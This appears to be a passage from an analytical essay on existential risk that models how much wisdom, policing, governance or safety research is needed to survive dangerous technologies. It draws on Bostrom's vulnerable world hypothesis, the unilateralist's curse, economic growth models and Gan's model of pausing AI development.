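The assumption most worth challenging is that nobody defends against the actors. If defenders stop a share b of all attempts, the yearly risk falls from E × P to E × P × (1 − b). They can also reduce E by denying would-be attackers something they need, or by making the world resilient enough that fewer people could do catastrophic harm.

Suppose each of the 180,000 has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. The median survival time is then under 40 years, and the chance of surviving a century is about 17 per cent. Cutting E to about 5,000 would raise this to 95 per cent without making anyone kinder or more careful. A society can control the materials and services that all these people would need, though it cannot remove their knowledge. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that the machines are not sold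 to just anyone. He also recommends background checks for staff in some laboratories. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also favours screening DNA orders, along with restricting dangerous help from AI systems.

E therefore depends on a technology's surroundings as well as on the technology itself. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives the example of fire, which is much easier to deal with where there are fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Bostrom similarly says that a period of vulnerability ends once people can affordably stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. He would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit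 goes to people who did not pay for it, and he suggests looking at taxes on the harm technologies do to others.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks defenders should start earlier still. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers could identify the dangerous ones before anybody invents them. He accepts that critics may think the task too complex, but answers that experts have wrongly called many projects impossible. Even a partial map would help a regulator decide which materials to control. It would also help anyone looking for the most dangerous discoveries, a problem that his comparison with a good car mechanic leaves out.

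A well-run chokepoint shifts the need for reliability from thousands of individuals to the institutions that operate it, which are few enough to inspect. This works only while a chokepoint exists, and Bostrom's main concern is a technology that has none.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from materials found in any town. If governments banned the relevant physics, other scientists would rediscover it, and the materials would be too common to confiscate. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost nobody wanted this.

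Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation, a lower bar than existential catastrophe, as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

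The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives are diverse. Many actors respond largely to self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

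A campaign to make people wiser or kinder would try to shrink that residual, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P halves the yearly risk. The results differ because Bostrom doesn't know how destructive the new technology would be. Devastation might require a thousand attackers or only one, and he treats each power of ten for the number required as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 30 per cent of one power of ten, so the benefit is about 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and 5 per cent if it spans six.

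Bostrom sees more hope in better motives when only a few powerful actors matter. One of his examples is a technology that gives a large advantage to whichever state strikes first. The danger then comes from ordinary fear on both sides, and he observes that it would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In another kind of vulnerability, millions of people each do slight damage for private gain. He thinks that if an action saved people more than perhaps 1 per cent of their income, half the world might take it even though the combined effect would be ruinous. Doubling the sacrifice people would accept, from 1 to 2 per cent of income, would help only if the action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

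Bostrom thinks that neither stopping technology nor improving motives would be enough, so he concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world requires two capacities. The first is preventive policing effective enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, even if no punishment would deter them. The second is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a technology destructively and to make every state police its own territory. Some vulnerabilities require only one of these capacities, while others require both.

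How effective the policing must be depends on how many people could end civilisation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual group that nobody can deter. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Suppose that all of them could end civilisation alone and that each would try once in 50 years, which makes 160 attempts a year. For a 95 per cent chance of surviving a century, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 300,000. If only 180,000 people had the ability, the same assumptions would give one attempt every 280 years or so, and the police would need to stop only six out of seven. Limiting access in this way increases the share of attempts the police could miss by a factor of more than 40,000, so a society that still has a chokepoint has a strong reason to protect it.

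Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not argue that it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Critics question both the trend and the reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also cites Sandberg, who co-wrote the model of steps and reported in 2018 finding no strong trend in the damage small actors do. On one index of weapons, an assault rifle and a nuclear bomb offer about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

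These observations make it harder to claim that E has been climbing steadily, and anyone who puts a number on E should address them. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Bostrom worries about a sudden jump. The record of past attacks would look flat until the year somebody removed the last difficult step. Hanson also objects to basing policy on extreme cases. He suggests that for every unlikely disaster more government would prevent, there may be another it would cause, and it is hard to weigh the two.

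Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously and calls its rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He points out that no ordinary experiment can decide between the two, because they concern every technology people might ever invent, but evidence can make either more plausible. It would seem absurd to someone who knew nothing of nuclear physics that two inert pieces of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. He thinks many technology enthusiasts have never defended their belief in a friendly world and hold it only because it is the usual view.

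### When the protection is itself a danger

To illustrate extreme policing, Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He warns that such a system would help despots to protect themselves from rebellion and majorities to suppress unpopular ways of life. Even if a government built it only for emergencies, the result would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever next took office. He adds that a world government would create a single point of failure, because a bad one might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He deliberately leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

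Sotos's formula can be used to compare the danger of a world government with the danger it is supposed to remove. If one government replaced all the other actors, E would fall to one, and that government could run a yearly risk of up to 1 in 1,950 and still meet the target. But a permanent worldwide tyranny could destroy most of humanity's potential, so it would count as an existential catastrophe too. A world government with a 1 in 500 chance each year of becoming such a tyranny would have an 18 per cent chance of doing so within a century, so it would miss the target even if it prevented every attack.

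Surveillance might also make people more dangerous. Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and that repression adds people to it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites an alien civilisation to invade. If a surveillance state stopped nine attempts out of ten but made people ten times as likely to make one, as many attempts would succeed as before. The factor of ten is only an example, since Ćirković's main illustration is fictional and he does not measure the effect. But the mechanism is plausible enough that an assessor should not treat P as fixed when judging a plan for more policing.

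Nielsen and Bostrom both look for safer ways to design surveillance. Nielsen asks whether engineers and lawyers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that existing systems have had so little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to make. Bostrom suggests that the system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that each official should see only the information needed for a particular decision. Neither shows that such a system can be built. Waiting for proof of danger is also risky. Bostrom expects a reliable system to take many years to set up, and in a bad case the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

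### The unilateralist's curse

Removing every malicious actor would still leave well-meaning people who make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought that a few could do little harm, and his mistake alone was enough to give the country one of its worst pests.

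In their model, an action has a true value V for the common good, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N actors estimates the value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one actor wrongly proceeds with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the action's harm equals two standard deviations of those errors, so only an unusually large error could make it look good. A single actor proceeds 2.3 per cent of the time. The chance that none of 30 equally careful actors proceeds is 0.977^30, or about 50 per cent, so at least one goes ahead about half the time.

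| How harmful the action is | 1 actor | 5 actors | 30 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 58% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 11% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% | 13% |

Even if the average judgement of the 30 is excellent, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them. The larger the group, the further that person is likely to be from the truth.

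Rearranging this formula shows how much better individual judgement would have to be. To keep the chance of a mistaken action at 1 per cent, a lone actor needs errors small enough that the harm equals 2.3 standard deviations of its error. For 30 actors the figure is 3.4, and for 180,000 it is 5.3. Going from one actor to 180,000 cuts the permitted chance of a mistake per person 180,000-fold, but each person's errors need only shrink to a little under half the size of a lone actor's (2.3 divided by 5.3). This is much more hopeful than the calculation for malicious actors, but it assumes that extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. That may not hold for people who are overconfident or who have all read the same mistaken paper.

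Actors can also protect themselves without becoming better judges. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, require a larger estimated benefit before acting, or vote. In one version of the model, where the errors are as large as the typical differences in value between actions, each of two actors should proceed only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds one standard deviation. If an action is harmful by two standard deviations, at least one of five independent actors proceeds 11 per cent of the time, but a majority of the five would approve it only about once in 9,000 cases. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines,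 which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already manage much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs should sometimes pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because bad ones fail in the market. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme harms, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, where there are no such filters. A very powerful new technology may fit all three descriptions.

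Others defend acting alone more broadly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform, from wanting to please their friends to fearing prison. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall. For example, it might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. But most of these people could have done only limited damage if they had been wrong, so their successes are weak evidence about the safety of actions that could cause a catastrophe. The essay replies that the dangers of sharing weapons technology are widely understood, so altruists play only a minor part in spreading it. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine don't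 fit that view well. In the late 1970s they worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed secrecy was making the Cold War worse.

Giving everyone a veto would work poorly, because the same formula applies in reverse. If an action would be beneficial by two standard deviations and all 30 actors had to agree, at least one would block it about half the time. One reader of the essay suggested a better rule, which is to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People would keep forming their own opinions, which makes their combined judgement more accurate, but leave the decision to the group. They would need to know who else could act, and be able to restrain a member who lost the vote and wanted to go ahead anyway. Nine governments might manage both, but with 180,000 people in many countries, someone would first have to identify them all.

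## Working out what the speed of change demands

People have mostly learned to handle technology by making mistakes with it. Tegmark's examples are fire, which led people to invent alarms and extinguishers, and the car, which led them to introduce driving schools, seat belts and airbags. People's wisdom could lag behind their technology because they had time to catch up. He thinks this no longer works for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and powerful AI, where people may not get a second chance.

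His argument holds for mistakes that nobody survives, but a technology that could kill everyone may first fail in smaller ways. The NRC wrote its safety goals after Three Mile Island, which both the industry and the people living nearby survived. So it matters whether a small mistake comes first, and how long people then have to act on it.

Suppose a harm grows exponentially, doubling every D years, and people first notice it at a fraction f of the size that would be catastrophic. They then have D × log₂(1/f) years to respond.

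| The harm doubles every | Noticed at 10% of catastrophic size | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33 years | 66 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 6 months | 20 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 10 months |

Noticing a harm when it is a tenth of the size gives people 3.3 more doublings in which to respond, however fast it grows. That is 33 years if the harm doubles every decade, but only about 100 days if it doubles every month. If the harm arrives at full size, as when somebody removes the last difficult step in making a weapon, people have no time to respond, and Tegmark's conclusion holds.

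### A race between two growth rates

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built an economic model that can test Schmachtenberger's claim on Future Thinkers that exponential power needs exponentially better choices. Some of the model's workers and scientists produce consumer goods, and the rest produce safety, which covers everything from pollution control to arms treaties and secure laboratories. The hazard rate in any year is

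risk = δ × C^ε × H^−β,

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ is a constant. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, risk rises by about ε per cent. If safety output rises by 1 per cent, risk falls by about β per cent.

Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the climate, for instance, responds to total emissions. Risk therefore depends on the size of the economy. Doubling both consumption and safety output multiplies risk by 2^(ε − β), so when ε is larger than β, a larger economy is more dangerous even if the ratio of safety output to consumption stays the same.

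Under the formula, risk grows at ε × g_C − β × g_H if consumption grows at a rate g_C and safety output at g_H. The first term is the growth of danger, and the second is the growth of safety, weighted by its effect. If the second term exceeds the first by a constant margin m, risk shrinks at the rate m, and the yearly risks over the whole future add up to today's risk divided by m. Long-term survival requires this total to be finite. If the two terms are equal, risk stays constant and the total has no limit.

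The table starts from a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The growth rates are invented.

| Danger grows by | Weighted safety grows by | Chance of catastrophe within a century | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5% a year | 95% | Certain |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | Certain |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If danger grows five percentage points a year faster than safety, the annual risk doubles about every 14 years. It passes 1 per cent after 46 years, and by year 72 the chance that humanity has survived is about even. If safety grows faster by the same margin, the total risk over all time is about 2 per cent.

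In this model Schmachtenberger is partly right. If consumption grows exponentially, safety output has to grow exponentially too, because anything slower eventually falls behind. But the two rates don't have to match. If β were twice ε, safety output could grow at half the rate of consumption. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, it would have to grow a third faster than consumption.

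The conclusion also depends on how the formula links risk to consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes versions in which risk rises more slowly as consumption grows. In one, risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds only a fixed amount to it each year. If safety work also divided that risk by the cube of the time elapsed, the total risk over all future years would stay finite, even though safety was not growing exponentially. The claim that exponential power needs exponential wisdom therefore depends on how harm scales with power, and it could be true of engineered diseases but false of another technology.

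Stewards who start with a high risk need a sudden improvement as well as a lead. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year, a five-point lead still leaves a total risk 200 times as high as a target of 1 in 10,000. Meeting that target through growth in safety alone would require cutting the risk about 22,000-fold in the first year.

### Whether rich societies choose safety

If a society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, safety and consumption grow at the same rate, and the society's future depends on whether ε is larger than β. Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending. But over the past century risk seems to have risen even though the share of effort devoted to safety rose from almost nothing. This suggests to him that ε is larger, in which case a fixed share leads to disaster.

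He thinks growing wealth offers a way out, because as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, as studies of financial markets and working hours suggest, and ε is not too much larger than β, even selfish and impatient people do best to move workers and scientists steadily into safety work. Risk rises at first, because the economy is growing and few people yet want to pay for protection, and then falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and it would explain why humanity might be passing through Sagan's time of perils.

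If ε exceeds β by too much, catastrophe is inevitable, because even a society that put nearly everyone to work on safety could not keep up. The limit on this gap depends on how strongly research output responds to having more researchers. At the low end of the estimates Aschenbrenner cites, catastrophe is inevitable if ε is 0.75 and β is below 0.5. He calls this case "surprisingly possible".

Some evidence suggests that people give safety more priority as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth in research on alternative energy. However, health care mostly protects the person who receives it. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they pay, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

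Thorstad raises two doubts about the model in *High risk, low reward*. The first is that its hopeful result assumes society divides its resources in the best way, whereas real governments face short election cycles and are tempted to let others pay for safety. The second is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. People who fear AI and engineered diseases blame advancing technology, which plays a different role in the equations, so results about consumption may not apply to those risks. Safety research can also create new dangers, as Sagan's asteroid system would.

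Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and largely answered the doubt about consumption. In their version, risk rises directly with the level of technology, and society can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. Risk still rises and then falls, and long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. In their illustration, risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Technology would allow consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year, but their formulas imply that in the long run people would accept slower growth of 0.8 per cent for safety. Risk would then halve only every 170 years or so.

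Even with this much restraint, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. The planner in the model balances safety against consumption and gives little weight to the distant future, so the policy the planner judges best can still miss every risk target a regulator has set.

Thorstad's doubt about governments remains, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusions depend on good policy. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a related problem with the original model. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear does not fade as they get richer. Knowing γ therefore helps little in predicting how much safety a wealthy country in an arms race will choose.

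### Why going faster might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe, which would surprise most people who worry about a wisdom gap. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, the risk humanity runs at each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the years it spends there, and faster progress shortens that time. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation at today's level would make catastrophe certain, because the existing risk would never end.

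In the abstract of a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business blog 2PM went further in *Strategy* (2026), taking the paper to show that danger is something to outrun.

The 2024 paper contains an example in which faster technological progress is fatal. Risk at any moment equals the danger of current technology multiplied by a safety factor. That factor falls as the inverse square of elapsed time, however fast technology advances, as it would if safety depended on treaties, trust between rivals or the training of a generation of inspectors. If danger grows as the square root of time, total risk is finite, but if faster progress makes danger grow as time to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and nobody survives in the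 long run.

The table of growth rates shows the same disagreement in numbers. In the world where danger grows by 5 per cent a year and safety by 10, the total risk is 2 per cent. If everything slows to half speed, the total nearly doubles, to 3.9 per cent, but if only the growth of danger slows, it falls to 1.3 per cent. People who disagree about slowing technology down may therefore be disagreeing about whether wisdom grows with technology or separately from it.

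### The least a controller must have

Growth models treat safety as a quantity that people can produce, but they don't specify what abilities a steward needs. Two results from control theory set lower limits on those abilities.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. If any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Suppose that this condition holds for a plant that can go wrong in 12 ways and whose operators have 3 possible responses. Their best choices still leave at least 12 ÷ 3, or 4, possible outcomes. To reach the same good outcome every time, they need at least 12 responses.

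A technology that keeps producing new kinds of failure would therefore need stewards who keep adding new kinds of response. But the law stops applying if one response works against many faults. A firebreak stops fires however they started, and a check on DNA orders could stop many different diseases. Stewards can also reduce the number of faults, for instance by requiring every reactor to have the same design.

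The data-rate theorem links how fast a system changes to how much information is needed to control it. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes it as a formula for the smallest capacity a communication channel must exceed for a controller to stabilise a system through it. For example, suppose an engineer is steering a machine whose deviation from its course doubles at every step. If she knows its position to within one metre, her uncertainty grows to two metres a step later. A message of one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can tell her which half of that range the machine is in and bring the uncertainty back to one metre. If she receives less than one bit per step, her uncertainty grows without limit. She needs more than one bit because exactly one only offsets the doubling, and small new disturbances would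 still add up.

If the deviation multiplies by λ at each step, the minimum is log₂ λ bits per step. For a system with several unstable parts, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors, as *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) states. A process that doubles every two years needs at least half a bit a year, and one that doubles every month needs at least 12 bits a year.

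This minimum does not rise over time. A process that grows at a steady exponential rate needs feedback at a constant rate, provided the controller keeps the deviation small from the start. That counts against Schmachtenberger's claim, because a steward can control an exponential process without becoming exponentially better.

Both results apply to societies only by loose analogy. Governments could not manage AI just by answering 12 yes-or-no questions a year. The engineer watches one quantity, knows how it grows, can correct it as strongly as she likes and has no opponent. She also knows where the machine should go, while societies argue about where they should go and usually want the technology itself to keep growing. Delay makes even her job harder, because an error that doubles at each step grows 32-fold if her correction arrives five steps late.

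Control theorists have studied some of these complications. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when messages can arrive garbled, the channel used to stabilise a system has to meet a stricter condition than a simple bit rate. *Invariance Properties* adds that for nonlinear systems, whose behaviour can change with the size of the deviation, holding the system near one point and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. A government's success with small incidents would then be weak evidence that it could recover from a large one. The analogy is useful for ruling out inadequate stewards, because one that has too few responses, or learns about problems too slowly, will fail however good its intentions are.

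### Law on a slower clock

Institutions are often too slow. The NRC set its numerical safety goals 32 years after Congress demanded adequate protection. Uricchio and Scagliola write in *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) that people often see regulating new technology as catching up, because legislators act too late.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a scenario from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to show how little time there might be to act. In the forecast, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. The project puts the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in that period at 75 per cent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers, which give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for comparable risks. In his model, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last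 three months, but the risk first exceeds his proposed limit of about 5 per cent a month just after month 13. An agency that waited until then to act would have less than five months left.

An agency could respond faster if it already had the staff, data and legal power to act when a measurement crossed a threshold. Uricchio and Scagliola similarly argue that anticipation means building the capabilities of institutions, since nobody can predict outcomes precisely. Public bodies can change quickly when they want to. Uricchio and Scagliola cite figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that the share of tax administrations using AI rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2023. Those figures measure only adoption, though, and an agency can adopt a tool without judging any better.

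### Slowing down to lower the demand

The other way to close the gap is to slow the technology. Gan's model shows when this helps. He writes the monthly hazard as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is how capable the AI is, h is the danger of having such a system in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. The total danger from the steps does not change, and the danger from systems already in use lasts longer. The benefit has to come from S, so a pause in which nobody learns anything makes matters worse.

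If developers pause for 12 months at the start, and each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent. The wait adds little risk because the first system is still fairly weak. Just before the end, with the most powerful system already running, a pause of a single month would carry a risk of more than 40 per cent. Gan chose the figure of 8.3 per cent to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate of what a strict safety regime would achieve, so his result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that a real pause would work this well.

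Gan also calculates a minimum learning time. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as his limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even with all available computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes nearly three months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months, whatever the schedule. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 per cent to 100 per cent speeds up learning only 2.7-fold, because he assumes diminishing returns.

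Gan allows 30 months in total, because he assumes that a rival would catch up if the leader fell more than a year behind the original schedule. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy can satisfy both the limit on risk and the limit on delay. Nobody has measured that productivity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that whether slower research raises or lowers total risk depends on the hazards and on how much safety work achieves, not on anyone's preferences. Amodei, who announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model, has argued that today's AI systems make safety research much more productive than it was. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but says it gives a regulator no number to rely on.

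In *Existential Risk and Growth*, slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed three conditions under which someone who cares only about reducing total risk should want faster AI. AI must speed up technology across the board. Danger must depend mainly on the level of technology, or rise not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. And policymakers must strike the best balance between safety and consumption. They added that this has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular branches of it. Gan's model also favours slowing a dangerous branch while safety work continues at full speed, at least early on. To do this, stewards have to know which branch is dangerous, keep the safety researchers working during the delay, and stop a rival from using the time to overtake them.

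## Deciding who or what has to be wise

A minimum level of wisdom could apply to every person, to the few people who control a technology, to the institutions they work in, or to humanity as a whole, treated as one agent. The choice affects how high the minimum is and how to test for it. If every person has to be wise, an assessor should look for the least reliable individual. If institutions can compensate for most individual failings, the assessor should look at votes, inspections and penalties, and may find that ordinary people are already wise enough.

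### Making every person better

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Savulescu and Persson argue that human moral psychology has not kept up with technology, and that the future of the species depends on changing that psychology. They think morality evolved to support cooperation in small groups, as Kaj Sotala explains in a *Book review* (2012). A sense of fairness leads people to make sacrifices for those they know, but climate change and weapons of mass destruction call for sacrifices for everyone.

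They also argue that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. A driver can kill several people in a minute but hardly ever gets the chance to save as many. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups can do enormous harm, and a large population is bound to contain a few people who want to. Making people cleverer without making them morally better would therefore add to the danger. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) add that traditional moral education is probably not enough, so people should also seek moral bioenhancement, which means improving their morals by genetic and other biological means.

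John Harris, one of their most persistent critics, replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. The two sides may be worried about different people. Better reasoning would help a well-meaning scientist who misjudges an experiment, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse, but it would not stop a competent murderer.

Harris also disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about freedom. Persson and Savulescu imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that people would keep extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom they would lose. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good can count as a moral enhancement.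 But the machine would leave everyone's character unchanged. It is an extreme form of policing, so it would lower the standard that individuals have to meet without helping them to meet it.

Uptake is a more practical problem. Suppose a treatment made everyone who took it completely safe, and consider the earlier example of 180,000 people who each have a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of ending civilisation. About 97 per cent of them would have to take the treatment to give civilisation a 95 per cent chance of surviving a century, and the dangerous ones would have to be as willing as the rest. If the dangerous ones refused, the treatment would achieve nothing. The title of a blog post by Andersson (2014), *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*, points to a related difficulty. People too selfish to make sacrifices for strangers may also be too selfish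 to be treated for their sake, or to vote for a government that would require it.

Better motives could make some people more dangerous, as *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues. Somebody convinced that humanity causes more suffering than it prevents might feel more obliged to act on that belief if he became more altruistic. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found writers still arguing over whether people could ever agree on what the treatment should involve. No known drug or genetic change reliably makes people morally better, so moral bioenhancement offers no way of meeting a minimum level of wisdom soon.

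### Humanity as one agent

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks for wisdom from humanity as a whole. He treats humanity as an immature agent that could grow up by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad examines this idea in *High risk, low reward* and finds it as lacking in detail as Sagan's appeal to wisdom. Bostrom has described an optimist who hopes that prejudice will decline and that people will get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks this hope is reasonable but that such trends are far too weak to end the time of perils.

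Thorstad then considers two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience, separately. On unity, he argues that uniting the world under one decision-maker would increase the weight given to existential risk by a factor of about twenty at most. Patience would mean giving more weight to future generations. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, and Thorstad accepts that such changes have brought more attention to the climate. But he doubts that a mostly impatient public would accept a government much more patient than the average voter.

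Thorstad allows that several virtues together might be enough. If unity multiplied the weight by twenty and patience multiplied it by a further ten, the combined increase would be 200-fold, matching the drop in risk that his example requires. Nobody has shown that patience could do this, or that risk would fall in proportion. His doubt about patience is easier to test, because experimenters can check whether a group under different rules treats its successors better than its members would acting alone.

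### What a vote adds to goodwill

Hauser, Rand and colleagues ran such a test in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five strangers formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20 and keep the proceeds. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Nobody could gain by holding back, since the people who benefited came later and could not repay them.

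When people chose alone, 68 per cent cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none lasted to the fourth. In most groups a minority had emptied the pool. In another 20 games, the five members voted on how much to take and each received the median vote, and all 20 pools lasted until the end.

A simple probability model explains most of the difference. Suppose that cooperators take exactly 10 units, everyone else takes more, and people decide independently. All five people have to cooperate if each acts alone, but three are enough with a median vote.

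| Chance that five people pass the pool on | 68% cooperate | 88% cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 15% | 53% |
| The median vote binds all five | 81% | 99% |

The second column is there because voting also changed behaviour, raising the share of cooperators from 68 to 88 per cent. Some people will hold back only if they trust the others to do the same, and a binding vote removes the fear of being the only one. On these figures, the vote alone would have helped far more than the extra goodwill alone.

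The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In a further 20 games, three of the five members followed the median of their own votes, and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues then simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from the decisions people had made. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived when the vote bound all five members, and 1.5 per cent survived when it bound only three. These results imply that each generation passed the pool on about 99 per cent of the time under the first rule and about 75 per cent under the second. Exempting two members might therefore look tolerable after one generation, but over many generations the pool almost always runs out.

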